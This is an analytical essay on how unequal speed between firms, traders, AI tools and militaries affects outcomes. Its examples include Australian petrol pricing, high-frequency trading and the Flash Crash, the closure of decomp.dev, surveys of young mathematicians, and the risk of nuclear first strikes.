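The clearest field evidence on unequal speed comes from a legal case in Australia. Five large petrol retailers subscribed to Informed Sources, a private platform where they shared the prices at all their stations every 15 or 30 minutes, and drivers could not see the data. In 2014 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took the platform and the retailers to court. It alleged that a retailer could use the platform to propose a price increase, watch how its rivals responded, and withdraw the increase or punish them if they didn't follow.

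Under the settlement, the supermarket chain Coles left the platform in April 2016. It also agreed not to use a similar service for five years, according to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026). The other four retailers stayed. Informed Sources then sent people to record prices at 75 Coles stations in Melbourne each day, and later at 98. The remaining subscribers could still see most of Coles' prices daily, so only Coles lost its near-live view of its rivals' prices. The ACCC called Coles' departure "an extremely positive step towards increasing competition".

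In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) found instead that margins rose after Coles left. They used daily prices from Melbourne stations between May 2015 and December 2017, excluding two months around the change. Stations there raise petrol prices sharply, then cut them gradually until almost no margin remains over the wholesale price, so the researchers compared margins at the same stage of this cycle before and after Coles left. On average, margins rose by 5.9 Australian cents per litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its four large rivals. Weighted by estimated sales, which gives more importance to the cheap stations and days that drivers prefer, margins rose by 51% at Coles and by 12% to 24% at the four rivals.

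Coles also began to behave like a slower firm. Its stations cut prices an average of 1.7 times in the first tenth of each cycle before the change, but only 0.5 times after it. Coles now stopped cutting once its margin fell to about 5.5 cents, instead of continuing almost to zero. Its rivals cut prices as often as before, but in smaller steps.

Coles' slowness acted as a commitment because its rivals could rely on its price staying the same for a while. When Coles could see every price cut within half an hour, it could not credibly promise to ignore one. Without that data, it was less able to respond quickly. Coles could also expect its rivals to see and undercut its prices, so a low price would win it few customers, while a steady high price would let its rivals charge more too. Byrne and colleagues call this "strategic ignorance". It made Coles the leader, like the slow shop in the example.

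Coles' rivals gained much more from this than Coles did. In surveys, the share of Melbourne drivers who named Coles as their usual petrol retailer fell from 44% in 2015 to 30% in 2017, although each survey had fewer than 200 respondents in the city. Using a model of where drivers buy petrol, the researchers estimated that daily profits rose 4% at Coles, 38% to 54% at the four large rivals, and 77% among smaller chains and independents. Together, the retailers gained about A$33 million a year, or roughly A$24 for each household with a car.

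Coles left the platform only after being sued, which is puzzling if leaving was profitable. Byrne and colleagues suggest that a retailer probably gained little by leaving, and that each would rather have stayed while another left.

The study compares prices before and after Coles lost access to the data, but it has no comparison city where Coles kept access. Prices in Sydney changed in a similar way, but Coles lost its data there too, so Sydney can't serve as a control. Coles' prices also began to diverge in March, a month before its contract expired, possibly because it lost access to the data early. Still, the researchers found no other major change in demand, costs or ownership that would explain the increase, and the new pattern lasted until several retailers changed hands in 2019. Byrne and his co-author Leslie Marx had worked for the ACCC on the case, and de Roos had worked for 7-Eleven,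 one of the retailers.

### High margins when every retailer was fast

UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports Byrne's finding that sales-weighted margins in Melbourne rose by about 30% from 2007 to 2013, when the large retailers could watch one another in near real time. This suggests that the platform did not keep prices low while all five retailers used it. Staff, rather than algorithms, set prices during this period.

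Byrne (2026), in *Negotiating Coordination*, describes the retailers' pricing moves as offers and counteroffers over how to share the profits. Coles and BP usually raised their prices first, while Woolworths waited a few hours and took some of their customers before following. When Woolworths waited too long, the leading retailer let prices collapse, in one case selling below the wholesale price for four weeks. Fast data helped because each retailer could see what the others were doing and respond. The study shows that coordination developed while the retailers were sharing data, but not what margins would have been without the platform.

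Equal and unequal speed can therefore both support high prices, by different means. When every firm is fast, each can quickly detect and punish a rival that undercuts the others. But when one firm is slow, the others can rely on its price, and it has less reason to undercut them. Cutting off one firm's access to fast data can weaken the means of coordination while giving that firm a new way to commit to a price. *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, a later theoretical paper by Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024), concludes that removing only one participant from an information-sharing platform may fail to disrupt coordination.

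### Learned collusion as a rival explanation

Pricing programs may instead raise prices by learning to collude. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, which Lamba and Zhuk quote, learning algorithms arrived at high prices without being instructed to. If one algorithm cut its price, the other punished it temporarily, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The algorithms in this kind of study usually set prices simultaneously, so neither has a speed advantage. The prospect of the other algorithm's later response keeps each one's price high.

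The German result fits this explanation better than the one-sided speed explanation, because margins rose only when both stations adopted the software, but it fits Lamba and Zhuk's model of two committed programs equally well. Brown and MacKay similarly suggested that either collusion or commitment by both stations could explain the results in an early version of the study.

The Australian result fits unequal speed better, because Coles raised its prices most, lost customers and gained least, as the theory predicts for a slow leader. But Coles' margin at the peak of each cycle rose from 24 to 27 cents and its rivals' rose from 21 to 24, which suggests that the retailers were still coordinating their large price increases. Byrne and colleagues also show that some models of collusion predict the same pattern of price and profit changes when one firm becomes slower. Most plausibly, Coles' new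 slowness raised prices in a market where firms were already coordinating.

Giving the slow firm the same technology as its rival would help show whether unequal speed or collusion is keeping prices high. Prices should fall if unequal speed alone was responsible, but stay high or even rise if the firms were colluding, because both could now detect price cuts quickly. The test works only if the slow firm gains speed without a program that commits it to responding to its rival, since commitment by both firms can raise prices by itself.

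A brief price cut could also help show whether the programs have learned to collude. Suppose the slow firm lowers its price for one period and then restores it. The fast programs in Brown and MacKay's models respond only to the rival's current price, so the fast firm's price should recover as soon as it detects that the slow firm has restored its own. If the programs had learned to collude in the way Calvano and colleagues describe, prices should stay low through a period of punishment even after the slow firm had restored its price.

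How quickly prices rise is weaker evidence for choosing between the two explanations. In Brown and MacKay's simulations, a naive firm facing a fast rival reached a high price within tens of periods, whereas some learning algorithms need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. But a firm could train its algorithm in a simulated market before using it, in which case prices might rise quickly under either explanation.

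Brown and MacKay point out that simple rules supporting collusive prices can look just like competitive responses to anyone who lacks detailed knowledge of demand. Price records alone may therefore not show whether a fast firm was responding to a rival's current price or punishing the rival for an earlier one. An investigator may also need the firms' pricing programs and records of when each firm revised them.

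## When do people give up or withdraw because a machine acts first?

A slow shop can do well beside a fast one, because both benefit from high prices. Slow work is more vulnerable when it pays only if nobody else gets to the reward first. If a fast system can take that reward, people have less reason to do the work, even when the system depends on their work.

Suppose an analyst can spend $60,000 to find out that a share trading at $10 is really worth $12. She then buys 100,000 shares in five equal blocks. Her own buying pushes the price up, so she pays $10.20 a share for the first block, then $10.60, $11.00, $11.40 and $11.80. When the company publishes its results and the price reaches $12, she has made $100,000, or $40,000 after the cost of the research.

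Now suppose a fast trader who has done no research is also in the market. Its software detects her first block, treats it as a sign that the buyer knows something, and buys ahead of her. Her other four blocks now cost $11.80 a share, so she makes only $52,000, which is $8,000 less than the research cost. If she expects this, she won't do the research. She would still do research that cost less than $52,000, so the fast trader reduces the amount of research without ending it.

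The example also shows how prices can reflect known facts faster while people find fewer new ones. If the analyst has already done her research, the fast trader gets the price to $11.80 by the second block instead of the fifth. This first-order effect makes the price more accurate. If she foresees the fast trader and skips the research, the price stays at $10 until the company reports, and the fast trader loses too because it has nobody to follow. Researchers would miss this second-order effect if they studied only what happens to prices once informed investors start buying.

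*High-Frequency Trading and Price Informativeness* (Gider, Schmickler and Westheide, 2021) reviews several economic models of this problem. In a model by Yang and Zhu, an investor who knows something tries to hide it from the fast trader by mixing random trades with the real ones. Prices then reveal less of what the investor knows, and the investor also does less research. In a model by Draus, research falls whether the fast trader learns from the investor's orders or gets a rough signal of the investor's information in some other way.

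### Less information in share prices

In *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, Weller (2018) tested this question on 54,879 stock-quarters, each covering one company's shares for three months. For each standard deviation increase in algorithmic trading, prices contained 9% to 13% less information before scheduled company announcements. The gap appeared up to a month before the announcement.

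For example, suppose good results will add $2 to a share's price, and $1.50 of that usually comes before the announcement, as investors work out what the company will report. With a 10% reduction, $1.35 would come early and $0.65 would come with the announcement.

Market data often don't show which orders came from an algorithm, so researchers infer this from trading patterns, such as the number of orders cancelled per completed trade. *Tick Size Tolls* (2018) studies a US trial that was expected to reduce algorithms' speed advantage. Like Weller, it counts any computer-assisted trading with very short delays as algorithmic. Such trading differs from slower trading in ways other than speed, so Weller's estimate doesn't isolate the effect of a speed advantage.

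The information that Weller found missing would come out within weeks anyway. Gider and colleagues studied how well share prices predicted companies' cash flows and investment one to five years later. They compared 18 stock exchanges. High-frequency trading, the fastest form of algorithmic trading, began on 13 of them at different dates, from 2003 in the United States and Germany to 2009 in India. Rules, taxes or fees had kept it out of the other five, all in Asia. The researchers could therefore compare changes on an exchange after fast traders arrived with changes in the same years on exchanges without them.

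After high-frequency trading began, share prices became worse at predicting companies' cash flows two or more years ahead. The decline was at least 0.5 standard deviations, and reached 0.71 for cash flows five years ahead. Prices also became worse at predicting investment. The effect on prices was stronger for large companies, where fast traders are most active, and for young and fast-growing companies, which are hard to value.

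Mutual funds behaved as if they were doing less research. Their holdings moved closer to the market's by about 39% of a standard deviation, and trades that changed their distinctive positions fell by 68% of a standard deviation. A fund that has found out nothing special about a company has little reason to hold more or less of it than other investors do.

Fast traders chose which markets to enter, so something else about those markets could have caused the decline. Gider and colleagues argue that fast traders weren't seeking out markets with inaccurate prices. These traders rarely hold shares overnight, so they can't wait years for a price to be corrected, and they arrived first in the United States and Germany, where prices were already relatively efficient. The growth of exchange-traded funds, many of which simply track an index, also didn't explain the results. But the researchers had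 to estimate the start of high-frequency trading from jumps in cancelled orders and falls in trade size, and their sample of 18 exchanges is small.

Other studies that Gider and colleagues cite support an earlier step in the argument, that fast traders can detect when an informed investor is trading. In Sweden and Canada, fast traders apparently identified large orders from institutions. The Canadian study also found that fast traders raised the cost of large informed trades. Evidence on institutions' trading costs in general is mixed. One study found that high-frequency trading raised them in the United States, while another found no significant effect in the United Kingdom.

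### When algorithms make research more profitable

Algorithms can also help the analyst. Yan (2019), a doctoral thesis from Duke University, reports that earlier work found algorithmic trading improves liquidity, the ease with which people can trade without moving the price much. If greater liquidity saved the analyst 10 cents on each of her 100,000 shares, she would make $62,000 instead of $52,000, and her $60,000 of research would be profitable again. Whether algorithms discourage research depends on which effect is larger. In a model by Baldauf and Mollner, which Gider and colleagues also describe, faster traders narrow the gap between buying and selling prices but still reduce research. Ordinary investors who do no research of their own could benefit, at least through lower trading costs.

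Two studies of companies' investment decisions reach opposite conclusions about whether algorithmic trading reduces or increases the information in share prices. Managers sometimes learn from their own company's share price, because investors may know things about its market that the managers don't. If algorithms reduce the information in prices, managers should pay less attention to them. Consistent with this, Yan found that where there was more algorithmic trading, investment followed share prices less closely and companies' operating performance later got worse. Aliyev, Huseynov and Rzayev (2022), in *Algorithmic Trading and Investment-To-Price Sensitivity*, found that investment followed prices more closely and that performance improved. They conclude that algorithmic trading encourages people to produce new information.

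Weller's results point the same way as those of Gider and colleagues, even though the measures and time horizons differ, so a decline in research is the more likely overall effect. But none of these studies measures research directly; they infer it from prices, funds' holdings or managers' decisions. Records of how many analysts follow a company, or how much funds spend on research, would test the mechanism better.

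### Market makers and the Flash Crash

Market makers can withdraw within seconds, much faster than analysts, who decide over months whether research is worthwhile. Market makers continually offer to buy and to sell, and earn the gap between the two prices. Suppose one offers to buy a contract at $99 and sell it at $101 while it is worth $100, so that each ordinary trade earns $1. When news moves the value by $5, a faster trader can accept the old offer before the market maker changes it, which economists call quote sniping. The market maker then loses $4 on the trade.

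If fast traders snipe two trades in every ten, the market maker earns $8 from the other eight and loses $8 on those two. That leaves nothing to cover the $3 cost of staying in the market. To break even, the market maker must move the offers to $98.70 and $101.30, and customers must still accept them. If fast traders snipe four trades in ten on a turbulent afternoon, the offers would have to be $97.70 and $102.30. The market maker might prefer to leave until the market calms down, at a time when sellers badly need someone to buy.

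US markets ran short of buyers on 6 May 2010, in what became known as the Flash Crash. A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures tied to the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as volume rose. The E-mini fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes. By then, standing offers to buy it had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The price began to recover after the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Meanwhile, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those shortly before.

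In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues analysed confidential records of every regular E-mini trade during market hours that day and on the three days before. They identified accounts that bought and sold throughout the day without building up large positions, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

The high-frequency traders didn't change their usual trading pattern as prices fell, but the market makers did. The link between price movements and the high-frequency traders' holdings was statistically much the same as on the previous days. Neither group had room to absorb the sale. On all four days, their combined net holdings stayed at or below 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell.

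An earlier version of the study (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010, revised 2014) concludes that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Like the market makers, they bought at first. Shortly before the pause, as the price fell further, they sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had accumulated. The market makers kept theirs until after the pause.

The trading records also contain signs of quote sniping on ordinary days. On the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders made 34% of all purchases that accepted the best standing offer to sell. Their share was 58% just before the best offer rose and 15% just after. The market makers' share rose only from 7% to 9% just before an increase. These figures don't show how the fast traders anticipated the increases, but they are consistent with fast traders taking outdated offers from slower ones.

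In the 2014 version, Kirilenko and colleagues argue that this activity makes it costlier and riskier for market makers to stay in the market. They combine this with a model by Huang and Wang, in which market makers who find it expensive to be constantly available take on too little risk to absorb a sudden large sale. The market may look healthy on an ordinary day, but it has less capacity to absorb such a sale. If they are right, fast trading had already made slower traders unwilling to take some risks before the crash began.

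The researchers couldn't estimate how much sniping costs market makers, because the regulator cut off academic access to the data after they published their first results. Their evidence shows that fast traders behaved in a way that would impose such a cost and that the market had too little capacity to absorb the sale, but not that the cost was the reason capacity was so low. Market makers might have been just as cautious without faster rivals, since the sale was enormous and prices were already unusually volatile. Traders could also withdraw whenever they wanted, because no rule obliged them to keep making offers in the E-mini market.

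### Expecting a machine to be there

In laboratory markets, experimenters can vary what participants believe about the other traders to test whether expecting a machine is enough to change how people trade. Farjam and Kirchkamp found that price bubbles, in which an asset's price rises well above what it is worth, were smaller when people expected algorithms to take part. Later experiments found no such effect.

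Even the positive result wouldn't show that people were responding to speed, because they might expect an algorithm to value the asset more accurately or be less likely to trade on excitement. The change was also beneficial, since smaller bubbles mean more accurate prices. To isolate speed, experimenters would have to tell every participant about the same algorithm and vary only how quickly participants believed it would react.

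### Volunteers who rebuilt games

By 2026, AI could do some kinds of skilled work in days that had taken people months or years. One example is decompilation, which means reconstructing a program's readable source code from the finished software. Fans of old video games do this to study how the games work, modify them, or make "ports", versions that run on other machines. The website decomp.dev listed these projects and tracked their progress.

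In October 2026 the site's administrator, who goes by Encounter, announced that it was closing. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the announcement. Decompiling a moderately sized game had taken a group of volunteers years, but recent AI models could speed it up considerably. Encounter wrote that "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken". People were copying unfinished projects and completing them with AI, without contributing anything useful to the original. Others waited for volunteers to do the difficult decompilation, then raced to release a poor-quality port based on it.

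The volunteers were in much the same position as the analyst. They worked slowly, and they kept their code open so that others could contribute. This let someone faster take the part of the work that brought attention. They could protect themselves by keeping the code private until it was finished, but then they would lose the help of other volunteers.

Speed explains the race to release ports fairly well, because a copied project would have no head start if completing it with AI took as long as completing the original. Speed doesn't explain all of Encounter's complaints. The site's progress counter had been motivating when "every fraction of a percent took real human effort", but it had become a contest in running AI models. A slow machine that did the work could also have made the counter less motivating. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports that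 Encounter had no objection to AI as such and thought it could be valuable when people used it properly. Some projects used AI themselves.

The closure was a real but limited withdrawal, in which one administrator decided to stop running an index. Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* (2026) reports that the site would keep its records of existing projects. McClure's *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (2026) reports that some decompilation communities had given up altogether. Neither these reports nor the announcement gives the number of volunteers who stopped working, and the amount of work could well have increased, since AI let many more people attempt it. Players who only wanted to run an old game on a new computer may have been better off.

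### Young mathematicians who expect to leave

AI also began solving well-known open problems in mathematics in 2026. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions that September and October. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions to open problems.

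The 70% figure describes what people expected to do, and far fewer had made a decision. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had already decided to. Even those who had decided had not necessarily left the field. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, takes the survey as a sign that the field is dying, but acknowledges that respondents may not end up doing what they said.

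Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an informal temperature check. It spread through departmental mailing lists and group chats, and people who felt strongly about AI may have been more likely to reply. The question about staying in mathematics also didn't ask for a reason, although the rest of the survey was obviously about AI.

Young scientists' plans can change sharply without AI. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical researchers soon after major changes to US science funding in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. Most of the mathematicians were also in the United States, so worries about money could explain some of their pessimism. To find out how many leave, researchers would need to follow the same people for several years, or compare job applications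 and doctoral enrolments in mathematics with those in fields where AI has advanced less.

The written answers give better evidence of changed behaviour, although they can't show how common it is. One respondent feared spending two months on a well-known conjecture only for an AI model to solve it in one attempt, a fear that had already put them off at least two projects. Another was afraid to share unfinished work and could settle only on problems that nobody had yet written down. A third said it was no longer possible to publish a partial result, because someone might quickly publish the full solution. A fourth thought it unsafe even to mention open problems or future directions in a paper.

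These people had a reason to be secretive. In one case, a laboratory showed its unfinished work to a visiting student, who sent the head of the laboratory an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. A mathematician who stops discussing open questions protects their work by giving others less information, much like the investor who hides real trades among random ones. This makes collaboration harder even if nobody leaves the field.

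### Separating speed from ability

A mathematician might give up a project because an AI model is faster or because it can do the work at all. Suppose a problem would take the mathematician eight weeks, and each week there is a 2% chance that somebody gives it to a model that solves it within a day. The mathematician then has about an 85% chance of finishing first. For a two-year project, the chance is only about 12%. If an equally capable model took as long as the mathematician, nobody who started later would finish first on either project.

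In this example, speed harms long projects most, because a longer project gives other people more time to try the problem. One respondent had this worry about problems that might take years. Researchers could adapt without leaving mathematics, by choosing shorter projects or problems that nobody else knows about. This would resemble the pattern Gider and colleagues found in share prices, where information about the distant future declined most.

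Other concerns, about ability and cost, would remain however slow the model was. One respondent asked how hiring committees would recognise talent if AI could reproduce a candidate's papers. Another pointed out that an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use and a $40,000-a-year postdoc might take the cheaper option. Others disliked working with AI, and would presumably dislike it at any speed. The survey didn't ask respondents to separate these reasons, so its results don't show how much of the 70% is due to speed. It would help to ask about specific cases, such as whether respondents would return to an abandoned project if AI could solve it but took as long as they would.

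Some respondents welcomed the speed. One could prove a supporting result in an hour instead of a few days, and another was working on several projects at once. One was relaxed about AI taking over because they had always cared more about knowing the answer than about finding it first. Someone whose next job depends on publishing a new result may lose far more if a machine finds it first.

Mathematics also differs from the stock market in what happens when people withdraw. The fast trader learns from the analyst's orders, so it has less information to use when she stops doing research. An AI model can find a new theorem by itself, so the number of new theorems need not fall when mathematicians withdraw, but people may understand those theorems less well. One respondent needed the results of a fully AI-generated paper but could not work out what its main theorem meant. None of its human authors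 could explain it clearly, and the respondent's own project had been stuck for several weeks.

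## Does faster military decision-making push an adversary to act first?

An analyst can drop her research if she expects a fast trader to take her profit, but a government can't withdraw so easily if it expects a fast rival to destroy its forces. It might attack first instead. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958). In the version included in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), a man takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, even if the other would only shoot for the same reason.

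### When striking first looks better

Suppose a country would suffer losses of A if it struck first, including the damage from retaliation, and losses of B if it were struck first. If it waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing. If the country believes the probability of an attack is p, its expected losses from waiting are p × B, so striking first looks better when p is greater than A/B.

If A is 60 and B is 100, the threshold is 0.6. Suppose the rival learns to plan and order attacks so quickly that it could destroy most of the country's forces before they could disperse or fire. If this raises B to 200, the threshold falls to 0.3. A country that puts the chance of attack at 40% would have waited before, but now striking first looks better, even though its rival is no more hostile.

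The rival's speed might also make attacking it more dangerous. If the rival could launch its own missiles before the first strike reached them, A might double to 120, which would bring the threshold back to 0.6. If each country could still devastate the other after being hit first, striking first would barely reduce its own losses. Strategists call forces that can survive an attack and retaliate a second-strike capability. When both sides have one, A is close to B and the threshold is close to 1.

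| Situation | A | B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Rival can attack faster | 60 | 200 | 0.30 |
| Rival can attack and retaliate faster | 120 | 200 | 0.60 |
| Both sides are sure to retaliate | 190 | 200 | 0.95 |

The rule assumes that a side loses the same amount by striking first whether or not its rival was about to attack. Schelling's more general test compares the loss from attacking a rival that would have stayed at peace with the loss from failing to attack one that wouldn't have. At the starting point these losses are 60 and 40, so striking first is worthwhile only if the odds that the rival will attack are higher than 60 to 40, which is again a probability of 0.6.

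Before the First World War, many believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, when in fact they favoured the defender. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) says this belief helped drive the rush to war, and finds a similar belief today that AI rewards whichever side strikes first. Even if that belief is mistaken, it could make leaders more willing to attack first, because they can act only on the consequences they expect.

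### Whether fear feeds on itself

Schelling found that two frightened countries don't make each other steadily more likely to attack if both calculate coolly and both know the risks. He assumed that each side had some basic chance of attacking when it shouldn't, for example through error or irrationality. He gave peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0.

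If the basic chance is 20% on both sides, each expects 0.64 from choosing to wait and 0.4 from choosing to attack, so both wait. Knowing that the other side is worried gives neither more reason to attack. If one side's basic chance is 80%, the other expects −0.14 from waiting and 0.1 from attacking, so it attacks. The first side foresees this and attacks too. The chance of an attack therefore either stays at its basic level or rises to 100%.

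For leaders like these, a rival's growing speed might make no difference for years and then lead both sides into war. Suppose a country sees a 40% chance of attack, and its threshold for striking first has fallen from 60% to 30%. It now prefers to strike. Its faster rival may not have intended to attack, but once it realises that the country prefers to strike, it also has a reason to strike first.

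Fear can build gradually between two people if each responds to it by becoming nervous, because each person's nervousness frightens the other. Schelling showed that warning systems can have the same effect even when everyone is calm. A system that misses fewer attacks will usually raise more false alarms, and a country that fears surprise will accept them to avoid missing a real attack.

Some invented numbers show how a faster rival could affect this choice. Suppose a country will launch its missiles whenever its warning system reports an attack, and launching brings a loss of 60 whether or not the attack is real. On its cautious setting, the system detects 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of crises in which no attack is coming. On its sensitive setting, the figures are 99% and 5%. If an undetected attack would bring a loss of 100, the sensitive setting is better only when the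 chance of attack is above 40%. If a faster rival raises that loss to 200, the threshold falls to 16%. Should the country switch to the sensitive setting, its rival's risk of being attacked by mistake in a crisis where it plans no attack rises from 1% to 5%, which gives the rival more reason to make its own system sensitive.

A good warning system also makes deliberate pre-emption less attractive. With the sensitive setting and B at 200, striking first on purpose is worthwhile only if the chance of attack is above about 98%, compared with 30% without a warning system. The country is much less tempted to attack deliberately, but it now risks attacking by mistake. The system reduces the temptation only if its warning comes early enough for the country to respond.

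### Launch on warning and advance delegation

A country that doubts it will have time to respond to an attack can adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation. Launch on warning means firing its missiles when it detects an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Pre-delegation means authorizing commanders in advance to launch under certain conditions, in case the leader is dead or out of contact.

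Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that if AI speeds up conventional warfare, leaders may fear losing so quickly that they have no time to make a reasoned decision about using nuclear weapons. This could happen even if AI controlled no nuclear weapons.

Launching on warning leaves little time to discover a mistake. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The system didn't use machine learning, and the incident shows only that a person can catch a machine's error when they have the time and willingness to doubt it.

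Delegation has a more mixed effect. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, although accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. In most accounts that Horowitz describes, if the system detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to transmit the order. Such a system could discourage an enemy from attacking by making retaliation more certain, and reassure its own side's leaders that they can wait. But it also creates more ways for a war to start by mistake.

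An automatic system can also be used to threaten. Schelling imagined a box with a roulette wheel inside that might start a total war on any given day. Its owner could not stop it until the enemy gave in. He suggested that the more automatic the device, the less reason an enemy would have to test its owner's nerve. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) examines how AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

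A country that is confident its second-strike forces would survive an attack has less reason to launch on warning or to delegate decisions in risky ways, because it can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling called for forces that could survive an attack and so would not be launched at the first alarm.

Having more missiles can provide some of this confidence. Schelling considered a country that needs 100 missiles left after an attack, facing a rival whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one. If the country starts with 200, the rival needs just over 200 to bring it below 100. If it starts with 400, the rival needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. Faster decisions would not give the rival those extra missiles, though they might help it hit mobile launchers before the launchers moved.

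Horowitz therefore expects countries that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI. He suggests this may help explain why senior US officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI into core nuclear systems, while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, which may feel more vulnerable, could find automation more tempting. Horowitz says the coming years will test these predictions.

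### Why AI may not be destabilising

The most serious danger for a second-strike force would be AI that could find it. Drones could follow mobile missile launchers, and sensors in narrow sea passages could detect submarines on their way to the open ocean. A country that expected to lose its hidden weapons would be more willing to use them.

Horowitz doubts that this will be easy. To destroy a country's mobile launchers, an attacker would have to track them all at once, pass their positions to its strike forces and hit them before they moved. Finding submarines would take a very large number of sensors, better batteries and smaller electronics, and communication between underwater vehicles would also be difficult. A single mistake could expose the attacker to nuclear retaliation, which is a strong reason not to try.

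He also argues that many warnings about AI assume armed forces will behave against their own interests. Leaders want to keep control over whether a war escalates, and militaries want weapons that work reliably. Countries already have nuclear plans for conventional wars that go badly, so a rapid defeat would not be an entirely new problem. Some uses of AI could strengthen deterrence. If a country with few nuclear weapons could trust an uncrewed submarine that stayed at sea for months, that submarine might be more likely to survive an attack than one that often returned to port.

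Much depends on whether people trust AI systems as much as their performance deserves. Horowitz expects overconfidence to be most dangerous soon after a technology is introduced, when operators may stop looking for errors. After some failures, they may trust it too little and ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. He thinks slightly too much doubt could be useful in missile warning, because it guards against accepting whatever the machine reports.

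### Faster decisions and faster weapons

Faster assessment of warnings could also give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a country can detect a missile 20 minutes before it lands. If confirming and assessing the warning takes 10 minutes, the leader has 10 minutes to decide, but if software cuts that work to 4 minutes, the leader has 16. Now suppose the attacker gets a missile that the country can detect only 8 minutes before it lands. The leader would still have 4 minutes with the software, whereas under the old procedure the missile would land before the assessment was finished.

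In this example, the attacker's weapon shortens the time the leader has to decide, and the defender's faster processing restores some of it. If the attacker only spent less time deciding to launch, the interval between detection and impact would stay the same. The attacker's faster decision would matter only if the defender had been using the time before launch, for instance to disperse its forces or negotiate.

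Commentary on AI and nuclear war does not always separate these effects. AI Frontiers reports that leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and respond, and that hypersonic glide weapons cut this to under 10 minutes. Defenders detect these weapons later because they manoeuvre around sensors and defences, not because they fly much faster than intercontinental missiles. AI may help to steer them, but the shorter warning would put the same pressure on the defender however long the attacker took to order the launch.

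Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. Both could be right, since a leader might receive a better warning sooner and still have too much to read.

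Dennis Phua explains in RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026) why an earlier warning might not lead to a calmer decision. Software can detect unusual troop movements in seconds, but leaders still need time to work out what the movements mean. In the meantime, they may feel safer taking precautions, such as sending more surveillance aircraft or raising readiness. The other side may see these as preparations for an attack and respond, so leaders have to interpret a crisis that their own precautions have changed. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) reproduces Schelling's similar point that the railway mobilisations of 1914 were dangerous to stop once they had begun.

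### Evidence from wargames and Iran

There is almost no direct evidence on whether faster AI decisions make nuclear-armed states more likely to strike first. Horowitz thinks it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability, because armed forces are only beginning to use AI for nuclear purposes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* says AI is already being integrated into nuclear systems. AI Frontiers argues that governments won't let AI decide whether to launch, citing a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. These claims are compatible, since a country could use AI in its warning systems and leave the launch decision to its leader.

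In a wargame, people play decision-makers in an invented conflict. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) used one to explore how AI and autonomous systems might affect a conventional conflict. Players chose how much autonomy to give their systems and used these settings to signal resolve and commitment. The systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended.

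The result shows how such escalation could happen, but a single game can't show how likely it is, and the RAND researchers describe the work as exploratory. Testing the effect of speed would take repeated games that differed only in how fast the machines reacted. Unintended escalation also differs from pre-emption, in which leaders choose to attack because they fear that waiting would be worse. The players' use of autonomy settings is more relevant here, because it suggests that people may show that they are serious by giving machines more freedom.

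A later set of games had a comparison group but did not vary speed. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, Jensen, Atalan and Macias describe exercises from 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players represented one fictional nuclear state in a crisis with another. The organisers scripted the rival's moves to become steadily more aggressive, and randomly chose which players would learn how far the rival had adopted AI.

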